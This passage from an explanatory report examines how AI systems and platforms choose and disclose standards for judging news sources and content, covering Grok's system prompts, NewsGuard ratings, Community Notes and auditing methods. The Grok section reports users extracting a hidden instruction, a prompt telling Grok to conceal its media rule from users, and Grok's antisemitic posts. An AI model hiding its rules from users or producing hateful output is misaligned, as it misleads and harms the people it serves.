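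The survey's questions may have suggested some of the words. The most common word family was "ethics", and one question asked how research could remain "ethically grounded". Seven of the ten most common word families, including "risk", "talent" and "environment" (as in the business environment), appear in the questions.

The ministry's summary lists the theme of AI adoption second because it follows the order of the survey. BetaKit's journalists are careful readers, but they had no numbers to go by, so they mistook this order for a ranking and also suggested that the ministry had overstated the importance of productivity.

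In response, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the published data but didn't explain how the ministry had weighted the answers. The government has since published the strategy, titled *AI for All*.

### Grok's instructions about the media

A company can also give its model private rules about which sources to trust. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to reveal an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had added it without approval, but outsiders could not verify his explanation.

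In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In the early July version, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides when analysing current events, but also to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI added that Grok didn't need to mention this to the user, and that it shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

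On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims but kept the one about the media. It later mainly blamed separate instructions, active for about 16 hours, which had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering. Users then noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

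Grok's rule about the media was partly justified, because newspapers do publish slanted opinion. But it singled out the media, when posts by politicians, companies and users of Musk's social network X can be just as slanted. Someone who only read Grok's answers would not have known about the rule. Once xAI published it, people could debate it, though the text alone doesn't show how much it changed the sources Grok used.

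### NewsGuard's published ratings

NewsGuard, by contrast, has always published its standard. Anyone can read its nine criteria, and subscribers can read the reasons for each site's score. But conservative politicians and publishers still accuse it of bias, and the dispute is now in court.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator, ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to its founding in 2018. That September, the FTC let the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG merge on conditions that in effect stop them from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups on nearly the same terms and withdrew its demand for documents. It also reports that a judge declined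 to block the FTC's actions for the time being, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and that NewsGuard appealed.

Another advertising group, Havas, has since accepted a similar order, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders, according to the FTC. NewsGuard filed its arguments in the appeal in June (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). By early October, the judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

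The FTC says the case is about collusion. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, writes that advertising agencies may have illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers. He points out that the FTC sent 17 civil investigative demands, including to organisations that don't rate news, and that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published in the nine months since it received one.

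NewsGuard replies that the government is punishing it for its opinions. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the Omnicom order, which restricts the use of ratings that reflect views about "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard also argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

The number of demands suggests that the FTC had a wider target than NewsGuard. But an agreement among agencies would be just as illegal if they based it on price or audience size, so the FTC didn't obviously need to mention journalistic standards. Ferguson had also accused NewsGuard of leading boycotts to censor conservative media before he became chairman, and he wrote the decision that cleared his own agency of retaliation. The judge's ruling concerned harm and didn't settle which side is right.

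NewsGuard and its critics disagree about whether its ratings are biased. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that NewsGuard gave 20 points out of 100 to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to Trump. Newsmax calls NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill a Democratic activist, which he denies. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published studies in which liberal outlets tend to score higher than conservative ones. NewsGuard responds that Fox News outscores MSNBC and that the conservative *Daily Caller* outscores the liberal *Daily Kos*.

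Neither argument proves much. A difference in average scores is evidence of bias only if the two groups of outlets are equally reliable, and a few well-chosen pairs are compatible with almost any average. Complaints from both sides, which NewsGuard also cites, don't show that it is fair, because a rater can be unfair to one side and still annoy both. Those complaints include a lawsuit by the left-leaning *Consortium News*, which a court dismissed.

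Publishing the criteria has at least made the dispute more specific, because Newsmax can see which tests it failed and contest them. But AI companies are among NewsGuard's customers, and a person who asks a chatbot about the news usually can't tell whether a score of 20 kept a site out of the answer.

### The American order on neutral AI

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

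The order allows a company to meet the second principle by disclosing its model's ideological judgements, for instance by publishing its system prompt or evaluations. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a summary of the model's training and limits, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

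Supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for models that put ideology before accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, which almost anyone would call a factual error. Critics, including the Democratic senator Edward Markey, object that the government is using its buying power to push companies towards the politics it prefers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma and gives no example from the right, so its own definition of neutrality could also be accused of ideological bias.

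The word "intentionally" also limits the second principle. Much of the bias that researchers have measured, such as favouring certain outlets or wrongly flagging comments that contain "you", probably comes from training, not anyone's decision. A developer could honestly state that it built in no partisan judgements and still sell a model with a measurable lean. Finding that lean would require testing the model's answers rather than asking about the developer's intentions.

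### The slant people see

Measured bias is a model's departure from some reference standard. Perceived bias is the bias people report when they read the answers, and either can occur without the other. In a 1985 experiment, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same television reports on a massacre in Lebanon to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. Conversely, if 55 of every 100 citations a model gives are to left-leaning articles, its lean is measurable, but few readers would notice it. Users of AI search also don't seem to favor or penalize answers based on the outlets they cite.

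For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, collecting 180,126 assessments. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

That agreement matters because the tendency that Vallone and colleagues found might explain why Republicans saw a slant, but not why Democrats saw answers as too favourable to their own side. Readers of both parties may still have mistaken accurate answers for left-leaning ones, but Westwood and colleagues think this unlikely, because most of their questions concerned trade-offs between values that facts can't settle.

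The study doesn't show that the models are biased by any other standard. An answer can seem neutral because it is vague, or because it presents a well-supported claim and a weak one as equals. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, the answers were more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. A company that trained its model only to lower perceived slant might end up with one that avoids firm conclusions, including correct ones.

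### When explanations raise trust

The neutral prompt changed the answers themselves. Other experiments kept the content or decision the same and changed what people were told about it, with mixed results.

Telling people that AI was involved can lower trust. Toff and Simon (2023), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, showed Americans AI-generated news articles and labelled some of them as such. Readers trusted the labelled articles less, although they didn't rate them as less accurate or fair. Trust fell mostly among people who trusted the news more to begin with, and the drop largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources used to generate it.

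A public body that labels its work honestly may lose trust that a silent competitor keeps, so public bodies have a reason to stay silent. The list of sources suggests that giving readers something they can check could help. Canada's ministry published the answers behind its summary, but a reader can't trace a sentence such as "many warned of an AI bubble" to the people who wrote about one.

Explanations seem to help most when people get a result they didn't want. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which students marked each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. When it gave them still more information, their trust fell again. Explanations made little difference to trust among students who got the grade they expected.

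An operator that surveys all its users may therefore find that explanations make little difference, because most users' comments stay up and they have no complaint. Explanations would make a difference to the few users whose comments it removed, who are also the most likely to accuse it of bias.

In *When AI Moderates Online Content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) told 676 people that an AI, a human or both had decided whether to flag posts as hate speech or signs of suicidal thoughts. Overall, people trusted the AI as much as the human. They trusted the system more when they could give feedback on its criteria, because they felt they had some influence over it.

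More trust is not always an improvement. The people in these experiments judged how a system was presented, and a company can present a bad system well. A feedback box that nobody reads might raise trust as much as one that changes the rules. Trust is useful to the person who asked about the pharmacy only if it rises when the summary includes her question and falls when it doesn't, so she needs to be able to check whether her question was included.

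## Ways of choosing and disclosing the standard

People can check an agent's judgement only if somebody has chosen a standard and disclosed it. Telling a model not to be biased doesn't set or disclose a standard, and it mostly failed when researchers tried it on judgements of news sources. More specific procedures work better, but each addresses only part of the problem. One may reduce errors, another may show whether errors affect some groups more than others, and another may settle whose standard applies.

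### Reliability scores beside a chatbot's sources

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its reliability scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension looks up each site that a chatbot cites and puts its score out of 100 next to the link. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in answer to a question about Ukrainian border crossings. TASS had a score of 15 and the label "proceed with maximum caution". Readers can also open a report on the standards the site fails.

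OpenAI and Google didn't build these labels into their chatbots. Readers have to install the extension and pay $4.95 a month, so most people who use the two chatbots presumably never see a score.

For a later NewsGuard audit, analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots to election questions involving 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). About 48% of the answers cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. NewsGuard chose the questions with these sites in mind, so 48% isn't the rate for ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the result because it sells a remedy for the problem. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36% of answers and right-leaning ones in 12%, which may only reflect that the progressive networks published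 much more often.

The main weakness of the labels is that people dispute the labeller. On NewsGuard's page in the Firefox add-on store, 128 of 247 reviewers gave the extension five stars and 93 gave it one. Reviewers aren't typical users, but a score without reasons will probably persuade only people who already trust NewsGuard. The reasons could be useful to everyone else. For example, a reader who rejects NewsGuard's verdict on an anonymous blog can still confirm that the blog doesn't name its owner.

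A label also comes after the chatbot has chosen its sources and written its answer. The reader learns how TASS rates by NewsGuard's standard, but not what standard ChatGPT used to choose TASS or which sources it passed over. Labels can help readers who accept the ratings catch errors, but they don't correct a model's unequal treatment of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and slanted ratings add to it.

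### Choosing a jury

Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B would call a certain comment a personal attack. On a jury with six members from each group, an average of 40% would call it an attack, and the comment would stay up. On a jury with ten members from A and two from B, the average would be (10 × 60% + 2 × 20%) / 12, or 53%, and the comment would come down, even though opinion within each group is the same. With nine from A and three from B, the average would be exactly 50%.

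An ordinary classifier learns its standard from whoever labelled its training data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing those people openly, as a jury. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. Their model learned to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment, as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.

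A developer then describes the jury, for instance six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every member's rating and reports the verdict of the median jury. It also reports how often the other juries disagreed, since a single jury can be unrepresentative. In the example, about 13% of random juries of six and six would have a majority for "attack". With ten and two, 48% would have a majority for "attack", 29% would have a majority against it and the rest would tie, so the developer would see that the second verdict is close.

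Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Non-White people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's raters, and non-binary people's share was 31.5 times as large. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The experiment shows that real moderators would choose a different standard from the one they inherit with a dataset, but not that their verdicts were better, which depends on whose standard one uses to judge them.

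A jury can also be less diverse than it looks, because members balanced by race may still share the beliefs that Sap and colleagues found to matter more than race. Developers can allocate seats only by characteristics that raters have disclosed, and the system rejects groups with too few raters. If the system misjudges most members of a group in the same way, drawing more juries won't correct the error. Atil and colleagues later found a similar problem with Hispanic women when they tested persona prompts.

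A jury makes the choice of standard explicit, because someone has to write down who decides, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the seats could depend on the subject, such as giving four of the twelve to women when an article is about women's issues. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which a moderator could use to explain a decision. The person who wrote the comment in the example would learn that it would have stayed up if two jurors from group B had replaced two from group A.

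### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, doesn't require anyone to name the groups. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, a program fits this model to all the ratings:

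predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ (mu) is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be. The program places raters and notes on a single line, where fᵤ is the rater's position and fₙ the note's. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of side. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other checks, including one that fₙ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

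Suppose 80 raters on the left (fᵤ = 1) and 20 on the right (fᵤ = −1) rate two notes. All are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.3.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Position, fₙ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For Note 2, the model gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 on the left and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 on the right, which matches the ratings. Note 2 has the higher average, but X would publish only Note 1. The left can't get its note published just by having more raters.

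The example leaves out a penalty that keeps scores low until a note has many ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after subtracting the model's other terms. Note 1 has an r̄ of 0.5, so it would score 0.35 after 20 ratings and reach 0.40 only after 36. A mildly favourable rating can even push a note back below the threshold, because it adds less than 0.40 to the total but counts as a full rating.

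Under this cautious approach, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every main condition except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had, but many stop receiving ratings within days. He proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. A broad sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published.

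### When a true note divides people

The formula does not test whether a note is true. If Note 2 correctly says that a politician's claim is false, but the politician's supporters reject the note, it stays hidden.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. It published 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Among posts that had a proposed note, fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign and 3% of those by Elon Musk got a published one.

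These figures don't show how many of the hidden notes were true, since divisive subjects probably attract more bad notes too. A partial comparison comes from 894 posts that fact-checkers identified as containing misinformation around the 2024 European elections. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reports that 11.7% of them carried a note or another warning label. X or the users who posted them had removed 19.5%, and the rest showed no sign of action.

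The model may also miss some kinds of agreement because it has only one line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, added a second line, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, and predicted ratings more accurately. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided people on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided people on it most.

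Adding the second line to X's program wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions of the model. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser, and more data can't settle that choice.

Smaller language communities face a simpler problem, which is that their notes get too few ratings. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the Greek figure would be about 11.7% if Greek notes received as many ratings as others. More Greek-speaking raters could therefore close the gap without any change to the formula. But the formula can't help when nobody writes a note on a post, which *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, calls bias by omission.

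One way to choose a standard is to require opposed groups to agree, so that neither side's view is enough alone. This may keep out errors that only one side would accept. But it also makes coverage unequal, because the subjects that divide people most get the fewest corrections.

X discloses this standard unusually well, since it publishes both the program and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the program and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. But Andreou and Sirivianos report that X keeps only its newest data online, and that the file they had used in June 2026 was no longer available when they wanted to run a further test. Meta uses a similar system for its own networks but, according to Laprevotte, does not publish the program.

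### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose Community Notes, but people's ratings still determine which notes it shows. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which their company, SpaceXAI, built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of people's ratings.

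The Community Writer first predicts which posts could earn a published note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably not find helpful. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

This design saves volunteers' time, but it could widen the gap on divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams and 6.7% of notes about immigration, so a program that looks for posts likely to earn a published note will tend to choose those about scams. X's quotas encourage every AI writer to do the same, allowing 50 notes a day at a 10% success rate and 500 at 20%. In the largest stream of posts, the design's first step already dropped about a quarter of those on which a human-written note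 succeeded.

Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI programs. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Some may have felt that way, but others may never have seen the post or had time to write. To learn whether AI notes help with divisive claims, researchers would need to compare how many false posts on each subject went uncorrected before and after the programs began writing notes.

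AI writers mainly produce more corrections and produce them faster. They don't change the standard, and they may entrench it because they learn from what raters approved in the past.

### Auditing a model with human labels

An operator can also keep its existing standard, measure how a model's errors differ between sites, and correct the counts. In the earlier example, an advice forum and a film review site each had 100 personal attacks among 1,000 comments, but a model flagged 268 comments on the forum and 196 on the review site. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen comments from each. In the forum sample they find ten attacks where the model had flagged 27 comments, so the model overcounts by 17 per 100, or 170 in total, and the corrected count is 98. In the review site sample they find ten where the model had flagged 20, which gives a corrected count of 96. The correction reduces the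 false gap between the sites from 72 to two.

Real samples wouldn't match the true rates so neatly, and a small one could be far off. Threadsafe, the auditing method that Yue and Vance propose, gets a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing which comments people read:

1. The model under audit and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small first sample.
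3. A statistical model learns to predict people's labels from the scores and from each comment's place in the conversation.
4. In four rounds, the program picks further comments for people to label. It favours those that would change the result most and those whose labels it finds hardest to predict, and it updates its predictions after each round.
5. It adds up the predictions for all comments, then corrects the total using the comments that people labelled.

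The final estimate is

Σ bᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers all comments and the second only the labelled ones, apart from the first sample, whose labels the program simply counts. For comment i, bᵢ is its weight in whatever the operator wants to measure, pᵢ the predicted probability that people would call it toxic, Zᵢ their actual label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and πᵢ (pi) the chance that the program would pick it. Suppose a comment with a weight of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.3 is labelled toxic, so the prediction was 0.7 too low. If the comment had a 1 in 20 chance of being picked, it stands for 20 comments and adds 20 × 0.7 = 14 to the total.

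For comments of equal weight, the chance of being picked is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability. A comment with a p of 0.5 is about 3.6 times as likely to be picked as one with a p of 0.02. Because these chances are known, the correction cancels the model's errors on average, so even a very bad model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

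Yue and Vance tested the method on their 1.25 million news comments. Haiku's flags had falsely shown toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, whereas the raters' labels showed it falling by 0.12. The table shows the typical margin of error for this trend, and the range that margin gives if the estimate equals the raters' figure.

| Comments labelled | Margin of error | Range | Excludes Haiku's +0.93 |
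|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 | −1.46 to 1.22 | No |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 | −0.66 to 0.42 | Yes |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 | −0.28 to 0.04 | Yes |

So a thousand labels, fewer than one for every 1,000 comments, are enough to reject Haiku's trend, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend. In simulated audits, the method's 95% ranges contained the right answer about 95% of the time, even with 250 labels. With 250 labels, a common method that picks comments evenly gave ranges that contained the right answer only 55% of the time in the worst case.

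An audit like this can reveal unequal error across a whole site, but a comment that the model wrongly hid stays hidden until someone reviews it. The audit also treats the raters' judgement as correct, so it doesn't measure error by the standard of people who disagree with them. Its results can depend on how many people label each comment. Toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely as others to draw a toxic reply when all of a comment's raters decided its label together, but 1.63 times as likely when a single rater decided.

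### Letting users or communities decide

If people can't agree on a standard, each person or community could use their own. Jury learning makes this possible because its model predicts individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions differed from a juror's own rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. An error of 0.62 can still put a borderline comment on the wrong side of a cutoff.

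A community could choose its standard in the same way. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a news-sharing network who lets members try different juries until they agree on one. She tests that jury privately, then uses it to decide which comments human moderators should look at first. Her members would at least know whose judgement they were applying, but outvoted members would have the same complaint as a minority in any forum with a hostile majority.

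Groups that set their own standards could also filter out corrections of their own mistakes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that American raters on Community Notes tended to rate notes as helpful on the other side's posts and unhelpful on their own side's. Suppose there are 100 accurate corrections, 50 for each side's posts, and each side accepts 80% of those aimed at its opponents and 30% of those aimed at itself. If people saw only the corrections their own side accepted, they would see 40 of their opponents' mistakes and 15 of their own side's. Each side would conclude that the other was wrong far more often, although both had made the same number of mistakes.

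This could overstate the danger, because people might choose differently for themselves than they do when rating notes for everyone. The danger also varies greatly between judgements. People who hide corrections may go on believing something false, but they miss little they need to know by hiding swearing. An agent could therefore let users decide how much rudeness they see, but still show them corrections that people on both sides have accepted.

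News sources are harder to handle this way, because trust in an outlet depends partly on taste and partly on judgements about facts. A user who tells an agent to ignore a newspaper also loses that newspaper's corrections of outlets the user likes. The agent could follow the user's ranking but add a line whenever an outlet it ignored disputes the answer.
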